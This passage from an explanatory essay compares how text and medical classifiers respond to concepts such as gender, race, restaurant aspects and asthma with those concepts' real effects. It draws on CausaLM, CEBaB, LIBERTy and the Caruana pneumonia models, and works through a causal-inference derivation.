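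The unsigned average is zero only if no sentence's output changes, and almost any change of wording alters a network's output slightly. The confidence interval for race in the balanced data, 0.012 to 0.016, excludes zero, but so would the interval for nearly any network. Interpreting a small value therefore requires a baseline, such as the average change from swapping two names of the same gender and race. The section on patient gender in medical questions returns to such baselines.

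Because the names in the balanced data are random, the association between gender and prediction estimates the signed model effect. This association is 0.02, with an interval from 0 to 0.05. So although the balanced classifier changes its output for individual sentences when the gender changes, it may have no consistent tendency to predict a particular mood for women. The figure for race is unusable because the printed interval runs backwards, from 0.02 to 0.014, and doesn't contain the printed value of 0.08.

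Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, repeated the experiment with 40,000 new sentences, new names from North Carolina's voter register and a simpler classifier on top of an unchanged BERT. They halved the sum of absolute differences, so their figures must be doubled to compare them with those in *CausaLM*. After doubling, the effects in balanced data are 0.32 for both gender and race, far above the 0.086 and 0.014 in *CausaLM*. In their aggressive data, where 80% of joyful sentences and 20% of the others had one gender or race, the effects are 0.45 and 0.38.

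Most of the 0.32 effect measured for both gender and race in the balanced data is probably a response to a different name, whatever its gender or race. That would explain why the two effects are the same. Lemberger and Saillenfest also left the text alone and changed only the part of BERT's internal representation that distinguishes men from women, or one race from another. In the balanced data, this gave doubled effects of only 0.03 for gender and 0.04 for race. In the aggressive data, it gave 0.56 and 0.42, so there the classifier did depend on the two concepts.

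### Reliance inherited from pre-training

Feder and colleagues argued that the gender effect in the balanced data must come from BERT's pre-training, since the mood labels had almost no correlation with gender. They also noted that the gender effect was six times as large as the race effect. Part of that difference may come from the swaps, since changing the gender alters pronouns as well as the name. They didn't train a network without pre-training for comparison, and the replication weakens the evidence from the balanced data.

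Other experiments support the explanation more directly. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) trained 63 film-review classifiers, one for each combination of seven public BERT models and nine training conditions, and compared their ratings of female and male versions of the same text. Almost all conditions produced a significant gender difference, and the differences came more from the public models than from the reviews. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in pre-training documents that mention stereotyped professions. In models of two sizes, this narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

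Pre-training isn't always the main source of a classifier's bias, though. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) studies two classification tasks, including guessing occupations from online biographies, and attributes most of the variation in the classifiers' bias to their task data. Earlier studies of BERT-like models also mostly found that a model's bias before training on a task poorly predicts its bias afterwards. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suspect this is partly because those studies measured bias differently before and after the training.

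Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure throughout, and studied larger language models that receive a task as written instructions, without further training. In each test sentence, a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they recorded how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The values with and without the task instructions had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. The researchers don't claim that one causes the other. The result is less surprising than it would be for BERT, since instructions leave the model's weights unchanged while training on a task alters them.

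The two sources can add up, and the race results in *CausaLM* show why testing the language model alone isn't enough. Race had the smallest effect in the table on balanced data but the largest after training on aggressive data, so a language model that shows little dependence on race can still become a classifier that depends on it heavily. Race may not consistently have a larger effect than gender, however, since the replication found the reverse on aggressive data.

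### Two audit measures that misled

An auditor without counterfactual pairs could instead measure the association between gender and prediction. In the bar experiments the association was higher than the model effect, but here it is lower for gender in all three versions. It also falls from 0.076 in the gentle data to 0.057 in the aggressive data, while the model effect nearly doubles.

Part of the reason is that the association formula takes absolute values only after averaging, so opposite changes cancel. But the value of 0.057 is still strangely low. If a classifier identified the mood perfectly from the emotion word and ignored names, and the four moods were equally common in aggressive test sentences, 75% of the women's sentences and 4% of the men's would be joyful, and the association would be about 1.4. The published value would fit test sentences with nearly random names, but the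 paper describes test sentences with the same skew as the training data. The safer conclusion is that association depends heavily on which sentences an auditor tests, and can be much too high or much too low.

The second measure is the gap in true-positive rates. For each mood, an auditor finds the share of women's sentences with that mood that the classifier gets right, and the same share for men. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares across all moods. For gender, it was 0.003 in both the balanced data and the aggressive data, where the model effect was largest.

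This can happen because the measure depends only on whether the most probable label is correct. If a joyful sentence gets a probability of joy of 0.95 with a woman's name and 0.80 with a man's, the classifier is right both times, so the swap adds at least 0.30 to the model effect and nothing to the gap. The measure can also wrongly suggest reliance on gender. If men's sentences contained more ambiguous words, a classifier that ignored names would make more mistakes on them, which would produce a gap.

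Another result in *CausaLM* casts doubt on the exact figure of 0.003. Feder and colleagues tested the classifiers trained on aggressive data on balanced sentences, and the gender classifier was 92.4% accurate. They then gave BERT extra training that made gender hard to detect in its internal representation while keeping race detectable. A classifier built on this version was 97.1% accurate, and the same treatment for race raised accuracy from 92.2% to 97.0%. If reliance on gender caused the loss of almost five points, the skew in the training data should have made the true-positive rate clearly lower for joyful men than for joyful women, with a gap well above 0.003. Either the lost points have another cause or the published gap is too small.

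The altered BERT can also be used to estimate the model effect when nobody can write the swapped sentences. Feder and colleagues compared the outputs of the ordinary and altered classifiers on the same text. Their gender estimates were 0.125, 0.135 and 0.241, against 0.086, 0.113 and 0.210 from swaps. The method estimated large effects well, but its estimate of the race effect in the balanced data was about three times the one from swaps, 0.046 against 0.014. Two separately trained classifiers would probably differ somewhat even if neither used race.

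### Later language models

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran the original corpus through 219 systems that rate the strength of an emotion. More than 75% of the systems tended to give one gender or race higher scores. The average difference was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it reached 0.34 in some systems. The unsigned measure can't distinguish these consistent differences in one direction from scattered ones.

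*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) later tested small language models on the same corpus. For seven of eight anger words, a model with 8 billion parameters rated sentences about women as more intense than sentences about men. For "angry", the scores were 35.8 for women and 30.0 for men. For "displeasing", a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored sentences about men 24 points higher than sentences about women.

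Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, came closest to repeating the swap experiment with newer models. They gave six models, including GPT-5 mini, 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, then the same descriptions with the gender changed, and asked which of 26 emotions the person felt. Of the 155 comparisons between men and women, four were significant at the 5% level, none of them for GPT-5 mini. About eight would be expected by chance.

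But this test compares how often each emotion appears in total. If changing a man to a woman adds "fear" to ten descriptions and removes it from ten others, the totals stay the same although 20 answers have changed. So the result makes a large, consistent gender difference unlikely in these models but doesn't show that they ignore gender.

Toker and colleagues ignored the signs of the effects, as *CausaLM* did, when they tested models that predicted workplace violence from invented interviews with nurses. Race had an effect of 0.224 on the language model Llama 3.1, gender 0.227 and age 0.226, while the effects on three networks trained on the task were between 0.35 and 1.31. They believe that post-training, in which developers adjust a language model's behaviour after pre-training, made such models less sensitive to these concepts. But race had an effect of 0.72 on GPT-4o, more than on any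 of the three trained networks. The three nearly equal values for Llama may also be mostly a response to reworded text, like the equal values for gender and race in the replication.

Post-training can also introduce a gender difference. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows the open language model OLMo 3 through its post-training stages. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people whose occupation and education were given, and in one setting it had to assign their gender. Each stage raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. In the text for the supervised part of post-training, words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, too little to explain the change.

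## Restaurant reviews and synthetic CVs: both effects measured on the same texts

The colour of a bar and the name in a mood sentence have no effect on the label, so a classifier should not rely on them. Food quality does affect what people think of a restaurant, so a classifier that rates reviews should respond to it, and the useful comparison is between the size of its response and the size of the real effect. Abraham and colleagues built a dataset, CEBaB, that lets us measure both on the same pairs of texts.

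### Rewritten reviews

The restaurant data began as 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to change one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left the rest alone. An edit could make the aspect good, make it bad or remove any mention of it. In an invented example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The rating falls to two stars if an edit makes the lobster terrible, and rises to five if an edit makes the waiter friendly.

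The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers judged whether an aspect came across as good, bad or unclear, and five rated each text overall from one to five stars. A judgement counted if at least three of the five agreed. The intended change came across in 99% of the edits, and 88% of the texts got a majority star rating.

Abraham and colleagues calculate an aspect's world effect by subtracting readers' rating of one version of a review from their rating of the other, then averaging the differences over all pairs. They calculate the model effect the same way, using a classifier's predicted ratings. Their main classifier was BERT, which they trained on 1,755 texts with only one version of each review, so that it could not learn the effects by comparing versions. The table gives both effects in stars, with BERT's figures averaged over five training runs.

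| Aspect | Bad to good: readers | Bad to good: BERT | Bad to unmentioned: readers | Bad to unmentioned: BERT | Good to unmentioned: readers | Good to unmentioned: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

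Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned and conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The signs all agree, and for a change from bad to good, BERT's effects for food and noise are within 0.06 stars of the readers'. But BERT's effect is 0.44 stars (45%) larger than the readers' for service and 0.34 stars (37%) larger for ambiance. Food affects the readers' ratings nearly twice as much as service does, but it affects BERT's only a third more. A restaurant owner who used the classifier to choose between a better cook and better waiters would therefore overestimate the benefit of better waiters.

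Chance is an unlikely explanation. BERT's figures for service and ambiance varied between training runs with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.01. The editing adds some noise. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these differed by at most one star in final rating. But if the effect of an edit varied by about one star from pair to pair, the average over the 851 pairs for service would still be accurate to about 0.03.

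A more serious doubt is whether the averages cover the same reviews. For any single review, the change from bad to good must equal the change from bad to unmentioned plus the change from unmentioned to good, so averages over the same reviews must add up in the same way. BERT's nearly do (for service, 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, against 1.42), but the readers' don't (0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, against 0.98). The three columns must therefore cover different reviews, and the counts support this. For ambiance, 947 pairs go from bad to good, but only 585 go from bad to unmentioned and 472 from good to unmentioned.

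The readers' figures differ from one another by about as much as they differ from BERT's, and the sum of 1.44 for service is almost exactly BERT's 1.42. The readers' averages also pool the training and test reviews. If any version of a review failed to get a majority rating, all its versions went into the training set, so the test set contains only reviews with clear ratings. BERT's effects presumably come from the test set alone. The gap for service could be over-reliance, or it could come from comparing different sets of reviews. To find out, one would have to compute both effects on the same pairs, which is possible because the dataset is public.

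Even if an edit's average effect on BERT matched its average effect on readers, the effects could still differ on individual reviews. If an edit moves the readers' ratings by three stars on one review and one star on another, and BERT's by one and three, the averages are equal but BERT is off by two stars on each review. BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.70 on the five-star task and 0.97 on telling good reviews from bad ones.

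### Whose world it is

The "world" in this comparison is a group of crowdworkers who read edited text and did not eat the meals described. The label "unmentioned" can apply only to text, since the food in a real meal always has some quality. If a real restaurant improved its cooking, it might also become busier and noisier, with slower service. The effect on diners would include those changes, whereas the edited reviews hold them fixed.

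The edits also sometimes change more than one aspect. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as bad ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as unmentioned ambiance. The readers gave them one and five stars, so the calculation attributes a four-star difference to ambiance, even though the edit reversed the whole verdict. Because the readers and BERT see the same two texts, such an edit distorts both measured effects, which may still agree but are no longer effects of ambiance.

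Despite those limits, the readers' ratings are the right standard for a classifier meant to predict how readers will rate a text, but not for a program that advises restaurants.

Researchers can also compare human and machine labels of the same texts without editing the texts, but this requires stronger assumptions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used 1,265 news articles that experts at the media-rating organisation AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. A language model scored how favourably each article treated its topics, and Chatterjee estimated the effect of these scores on the experts' labels and on the labels of three language-model classifiers. The effect on the experts' labels was not significant in any of nine groups of topics. The effect on the labels of a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on ideology labels was significant in three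 groups, although this was the most accurate of the three classifiers.

Chatterjee interprets this as a shortcut that the model learned in training, but the evidence is weak. The effects are small, at most 0.023 of the step from left to centre, or from centre to right, for each unit of sentiment. An effect that is significant for one labeller but not for another may be nearly the same size for both. And without edited pairs, the result could come from anything other than topic that varies with an article's sentiment.

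### A world made of equations

Toker and colleagues remove the doubt about the world effect by defining the process that generates their texts. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, has three sets of synthetic texts: personal statements by job applicants, posts by patients describing their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about their work. For each set, they specify which concepts affect which others and write an equation for each concept. They draw the concepts' values from these equations, and OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o turns the values into text, following an outline and an invented life story.

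For the job applicants, the quality label comes from a score:

0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + random noise.

Education runs from 0 to 3 and experience from 0 to 2, while volunteering and certificates are 0 or 1. The score, rounded to 0, 1 or 2, gives the labels "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended". A certificate adds 0.3 to the score, and because the rounding boundaries are one point apart, this changes the label in about 30% of cases. Toker and colleagues use the same unsigned sum as *CausaLM*, which counts a change of label as 2 because one probability falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The effect should therefore be about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and their simulation gives 0.599.

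The two texts in a counterfactual pair share the same random terms, outline and life story, and GPT-4o writes both with its randomness switched off. In one example, the original interview is with James, a nurse in a psychiatric department. Changing the gender to female also changes the department, because gender affects department in the equations, so the new interview is with a female nurse in intensive care.

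They trained three small language models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) on 1,500 labelled texts from each set, and gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 only written instructions. The table compares most of the effects with those built into the equations.

| Concept changed | Built-in effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Applicant's race | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
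| Applicant's age | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Certificates | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Volunteering | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Nurse's gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Nurse's race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Nurse's age | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
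| Nurse's department | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.20 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that trained models can track the built-in effects and that Qwen does so best. Qwen comes close on the nurses' interviews, where its effects differ from the built-in ones by 0.10 on average over all seven concepts, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa, 0.34 for T5 and 0.37 for GPT-4o. On the job applicants, the models track the effects only loosely, with average differences of 0.18 for DeBERTa, 0.22 for Qwen, 0.28 for T5 and 0.31 for GPT-4o. T5 does hardly better there than GPT-4o, which never saw the data.

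Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model gets the concepts' effects right. T5 was the most accurate of the three trained models on the job applicants, with 70% of labels right, against 66% for DeBERTa and 49% for Qwen, yet it barely responded to experience or volunteering. In the equations, both depend partly on education, so a model can predict the label fairly well from education while ignoring the other two. It then gets the effect wrong for every concept that education stands in for.

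The figures have no sign, so a classifier that favoured women by 0.37 would seem to match perfectly a world that favoured men by 0.37. CEBaB's effects, measured in stars, do have a sign and would show such a reversal.

### Responding too little to something that matters

Toker and colleagues suggest that post-training makes language models less sensitive to demographic concepts, and the built-in effects allow a closer check of this idea. GPT-4o's responses to an applicant's gender, race and age are 56%, 66% and 39% of the built-in effects, and its responses to a nurse's gender and age are 47% and 26%. But its response to education is also only half the built-in effect, its response to certificates is 38%, and its response to a nurse's race exceeds the built-in effect. These results therefore don't show that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts in particular.

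GPT-4o responds too little to most of these concepts, even though they do change the label everywhere in this invented world. One could call this under-reliance, the opposite problem to a shortcut. It reduces accuracy, because a predictor that gives a nurse's age a quarter of its true weight will misjudge the risk of violence for many nurses.

GPT-4o's disagreement with the equations is still not clearly an error. It saw neither the equations nor any labelled examples, so it could not have learned that a certificate is worth 0.3 of a point. It also answered a somewhat different question, since its instructions said that all the applicants were already a good fit and reserved the top score for the truly outstanding. The built-in effects are also invented. Toker and colleagues took the pattern for nurses from a real study in Minnesota and based the one for applicants on American labour statistics,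 but they state that their equations need not match the real world. They wanted to test explanation methods against a model's behaviour, and any consistent set of equations is enough for that. A model with better information about real nurses might disagree with the equations and be right.

In hiring, an employer may also want a screening program to ignore gender and race, even where they predict something. GPT-4o was instructed to use the demographic details, so its instructions don't explain why it responded weakly to them.

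The low figure for applicants' gender doesn't show how GPT-4o treats gender. In the equations, gender affects quality only through education, so changing an applicant's gender often changes the education in the text too. A model that ignored gender and responded to education at half strength would show about half the built-in gender effect. GPT-4o's response is 50% for education and 56% for gender, roughly as expected from such a model.

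Part of every figure may also come from changes in wording. When Toker and colleagues raised one applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium, the new statement also included experience of leading teams, which wasn't in the old one and isn't one of the concepts. Llama's nearly equal effects for a nurse's race, gender and age already suggested that it was responding to rewording, and its effects for the nurses' other four concepts are just as close, between 0.208 and 0.227. Four of GPT-4o's eight figures for job applicants also lie between 0.21 and 0.25, regardless of the built-in effect. Omissions may instead lower the figures, because a classifier can't respond to a concept value, such as a certificate, that the text leaves out. The 13 people who checked a sample of the texts found only about 85% of the intended concept values in the applicants' statements.

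In the patients' posts, cause and effect run the other way. The disease (migraine, sinusitis or influenza) determines the symptoms, so adding or removing a symptom in the text leaves the disease unchanged, and the symptom's world effect on the label is zero. Sensitivity to light nevertheless has an effect of 0.88 on GPT-4o and 0.69 on DeBERTa. A classifier should respond to symptoms when diagnosing a disease, so one whose model effect equaled the world effect here would be useless.

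### One change or a chain of changes

The crowdworkers changed one aspect of a review and held the others fixed, whereas in LIBERTy a change also affects whatever depends on it. As with severity and the sticker, this choice changes the measured effect, so a model effect and a world effect are comparable only if both come from the same procedure.

Gender and job quality are an example. Suppose a screening program reads an applicant's education, experience, certificates and volunteering correctly, weighs them exactly as the equation does, and ignores gender. By construction, no program could do better in this world.

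| | Gender changed alone | Gender changed, with its consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the applicant's real quality | 0 | 0.37 |
| Effect on the program's output | 0 | about 0.37 |

Within each column, the program matches the world. If an analyst edits only the word for gender in the CVs and compares the resulting model effect of 0 with the world effect of 0.37 from the full equations, the program appears to ignore something that matters. If the analyst instead lets education change in the CVs but takes the world effect with education held fixed, the program appears to have a gender effect of 0.37 where the real one is 0, which looks like a shortcut or discrimination. Both conclusions are false, and they contradict each other.

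This mistake is easy to make with real-world data, because different people usually estimate the two effects. Testing a classifier by changing one word takes little effort, and audits that swap the names on real CVs work this way. A social scientist's estimate of the effect of gender on careers often includes indirect effects, such as those through schooling and choice of occupation.

The two procedures can also differ when neither gives zero. In the nurses' equations, being male adds 0.5 to the violence score directly. It also adds 0.25 on average by making work in a department such as emergency more likely, and subtracts about 0.10 through its effects on licence and seniority. The total is 0.65, so by the rounding argument the effect should be about 1.30, and the simulation gives 1.27. Changing gender while holding everything else fixed would give an effect of about 1.0. A classifier with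 an effect of 1.0 would therefore be right if the other variables are held fixed, but more than a fifth too low if they change with gender.

Toker and colleagues found the same problem in a popular way of estimating model effects, asking a language model to rewrite the text with one concept changed. Earlier work had found this the best method on CEBaB. On LIBERTy its average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for a method that looked for similar existing texts with the desired value of the concept. The paper's explanation is that language models, like the crowdworkers, change as little as possible, so the models' edits resemble the ones used as the standard on CEBaB. LIBERTy's standard also includes the consequences of changing the concept, which the rewriting model has to guess. For the job applicants, errors were largest, at 0.59, when the instructions mentioned only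 the concept to change. They fell to 0.54–0.57 when the instructions also named other concepts and said which had to stay fixed or might need to change.

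## Asthma and pneumonia: reading a model's effect as a medical fact

Researchers who work with hospital records don't have copies of each patient with one condition changed, and they didn't write the equations that generated the data. They often have a model trained on the records, though, and can mistake its response to a disease for the disease's effect on patients. The best-known warning against this comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

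The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

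A less accurate program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in slides from a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

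The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned for other patients, perhaps pregnant women, who may also get more intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern for asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

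Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) of whom died. They used a readable model that computes the log-odds of death as a baseline plus one curve for each feature and, in this case, ten terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 patients held out for testing, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

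### Four answers to "what does asthma do?"

None of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care, so we need an invented example to separate the possible effects. In it, 10,000 patients arrive at a hospital with pneumonia, half of them younger and half older. Asthma affects 800 of the younger patients and 200 of the older ones. The doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward.

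| Patient | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death in intensive care | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no asthma | 5% | 2% | Ward |
| Older, no asthma | 15% | 6% | Ward |
| Younger, asthma | 20% | 3% | Intensive care |
| Older, asthma | 40% | 9% | Intensive care |

In the hospital's records, 42 of the 1,000 patients with asthma died (4.2%), compared with 930 of the other 9,000 (10.3%). The association between asthma and death is therefore −6.1 percentage points. Part of this difference arises because the patients with asthma are younger.

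The effect of asthma under usual care is the difference in death rates between two versions of the same 10,000 people, one in which all have asthma and one in which none do, with the doctors following their rule in both. The death rates are 6% with asthma and 10% without, so the effect is −4 percentage points, and asthma makes a pneumonia patient in this hospital more likely to survive. This is the world effect as defined at the start, because it lets the care change with the asthma.

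With care held fixed, asthma raises the risk of death. If all patients were on the ward, the death rate would be 30% with asthma and 10% without it, a difference of +20 percentage points. If all were in intensive care, the rates would be 6% and 4%, a difference of +2 points.

Suppose a model trained on age and asthma fits the records perfectly. It then predicts 3% for younger and 9% for older patients with asthma, and 5% and 15% for those without. Adding asthma to a file lowers the prediction by 2 points for a younger patient and 6 for an older one, so the model effect averages −4 points. This matches the effect under usual care. More records would not bring it closer to +20, because they too would contain no patient with asthma who stayed on the ward.

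Caruana and colleagues write that such models "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk". The models are wrong about what would happen to these patients outside hospital, which is what the project needed to know. But a health insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally get, and Caruana (2022) notes in later slides that the model is good for this.

### Using the score to allocate care

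Suppose the invented hospital drops its rule about asthma and gives its 1,000 intensive-care places to the patients with the highest scores. All the places go to older patients without asthma, who score 15%. Intensive care lowers their risk to 6%, which prevents 90 deaths. The patients with asthma are now treated on the ward, and 240 of them die, up from 42. Total deaths rise from 972 to 1,080.

This happens even though every score was accurate and asthma really did lower risk under usual care. The score estimates a patient's risk given the care that such patients used to get. To allocate care, the hospital needs to know how much intensive care would lower each patient's risk, which is 17 or 31 points for patients with asthma and 3 or 9 for the others. The 3% score for a younger patient with asthma already includes the benefit of intensive care, so it stops being accurate once the hospital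 uses it to withhold that care. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, patients with asthma would get high scores and return to intensive care, and the next retrained model would rate them as low risk again.

Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing their readable model by deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, deleting the term would give patients with asthma about the same scores as others of their age, 5% for younger patients and 15% for older ones. Their risks on the ward are 20% and 40%, so younger patients with asthma would still lose their places. To match those risks, the asthma term would have to be about +1.6 in log-odds for younger patients and +1.3 for older ones. Doctors would have to supply these numbers from their own knowledge, because they cannot be calculated from the hospital's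 records.

In the original project, the researchers had considered other repairs. They could have trained the network without the asthma patients, but it would have scored such patients as if they had no asthma. They could have removed the asthma column and retrained, but the network might have learned part of the same effect from features linked to asthma, such as wheezing. They could have relabelled every patient with asthma as having died, but that would have confused needing care with dying. An experiment that withheld intensive care from some patients with asthma would give the right data, but Caruana points out that it would be unethical.

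### Why the two effects can be equal

In the invented hospital the model effect equals the world effect, and this isn't a coincidence. Let C be the concept, here asthma, and Z the model's other inputs, here only age. The partial dependence of the model f on C is the average output after setting C to the same value c in every file:

E[f(c, Z)] = Σ f(c, z) P(z),

where the sum is over all values z of Z. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence as a way to plot what a complicated model does. Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that it has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to calculate a world effect from records.

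We can derive the back-door formula in three steps. First, split the average outcome under an intervention by the value of Z, which is always allowed:

E[Y | do(C=c)] = Σ E[Y | do(C=c), z] P(z | do(C=c)).

Second, if C doesn't cause anything in Z, then setting C doesn't change Z, so P(z | do(C=c)) = P(z). Giving people asthma does not change their age. Third, suppose Z blocks every back-door path, which is a path in the causal graph that connects C with Y and begins with an arrow into C, as a path through a confounder does. Then, among patients with the same z, those who happen to have C=c have the same average outcome as patients would if someone had set C to c. This means that E[Y | do(C=c), z] = E[Y | C=c, z]. Substituting both results gives

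E[Y | do(C=c)] = Σ E[Y | C=c, z] P(z).

If the model is accurate, so that f(c, z) = E[Y | C=c, z], the right-hand side is the partial dependence.

In the hospital, this gives death rates under usual care of 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 9% = 6% with asthma and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10% without it. Replacing P(z) with P(z | c), the share of each age group among patients who have asthma, gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 9% = 4.2%, their death rate in the records. So the same four outputs can give either the world effect or the association, depending on the weights.

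Zhao and Hastie give a real example in which, as with asthma, holding a feature's consequences fixed reverses the sign of its effect. In data on 506 areas of Boston, houses farther from the main employment centres cost more. But when crime rates, house sizes and the other features were held fixed, a random forest predicted that prices fall with distance, mostly very close to the centres. They interpret this to mean that people will pay more for a central house if everything else is equal, but that central districts have drawbacks such as crime.

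### Testing the conditions on the pneumonia data

The model has to be close to E[Y | C, Z]. An AUC of 0.858 is encouraging, but it measures only how well the model ranks patients and would stay the same if every predicted risk were halved. Still, asthma went with lower predicted risk in a rule learner, a logistic regression and the readable model, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them.

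The real data violate the condition that asthma must not cause any other input. The 46 features include wheezing, breathing rate and blood levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide, all of which asthma can change. If we set asthma to "yes" and keep wheezing fixed, we compare a patient who wheezes because of asthma with one who wheezes for another, possibly more dangerous reason.

The model effect defined at the start avoids this problem, because it lets the consequences of asthma change too. Call these consequences M. Averaging an accurate model's output over the values of M that go with c and z gives

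Σ f(c, z, m) P(m | c, z) = E[Y | C=c, z],

and averaging this over P(z) gives the back-door formula again. So the model effect can equal the world effect even if some inputs are consequences of the concept, provided that Z also blocks the back-door paths between C and M. But the analyst then has to know how asthma changes wheezing and blood gases, which takes more than flipping one entry in the file.

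The condition on back-door paths is doubtful as well. Smoking and poor housing could both affect asthma and survival, and neither is among the 46 features. Another problem is that the records cover only people with pneumonia. Asthma and a weak immune system both make pneumonia more likely. Pneumonia patients without asthma are therefore more likely to have another cause, such as a weak immune system, which may also make them more likely to die. This could make asthma look protective even if everyone got the same care. Zhao and Hastie warn about variables like pneumonia in this example, called colliders, whose causes become associated when an analysis conditions on them.

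Finally, every kind of patient must include some with the concept and some without it, which is plausible for asthma. But to estimate the effect of asthma with care held fixed, we would also need patients with asthma who got ordinary care, and there may be very few of them. A model with care as an input would still make predictions for such patients, but by extrapolating from other cases.

Cheng and colleagues study the easier question of whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome at all. They prove that the average effect of changing one input is non-zero exactly when that input is a direct cause, provided that the model represents the data exactly, nothing is unobserved, no input is a consequence of the outcome, and separate causal influences do not cancel each other out. Intensive care that exactly offset the harm of asthma would break the last assumption.

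When a direct cause is unobserved, as intensive care is here, an observed feature that triggers it also gets a non-zero effect. Cheng and colleagues call such a feature an activator and accept it as a substitute for the hidden cause. Asthma is probably both an activator of intensive care and a direct cause of death, with opposite signs. The theorem implies a non-zero effect but does not determine its sign. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts choose between equally accurate models by checking whether the features with non-zero effects are known causes. The pneumonia model would pass this check for asthma, since doctors regard asthma as a cause, but using the model for admissions would still be dangerous.

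### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that none of these conditions matters if the question is why a program gave a patient a low score. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, and a researcher can change them without knowing how the true features affect one another. The effect of setting some inputs is then the average output over the usual distribution of the other inputs, which is the partial dependence again.

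The same formula can therefore describe the program's response to its inputs without any assumptions about medicine, but it describes patients only if all the conditions above hold.

Janzing and colleagues were responding to a dispute about Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Each input's share is how much the expected output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The dispute is over whether to draw the inputs not yet revealed from their overall distribution, as partial dependence does, or from the cases that match the inputs already revealed.

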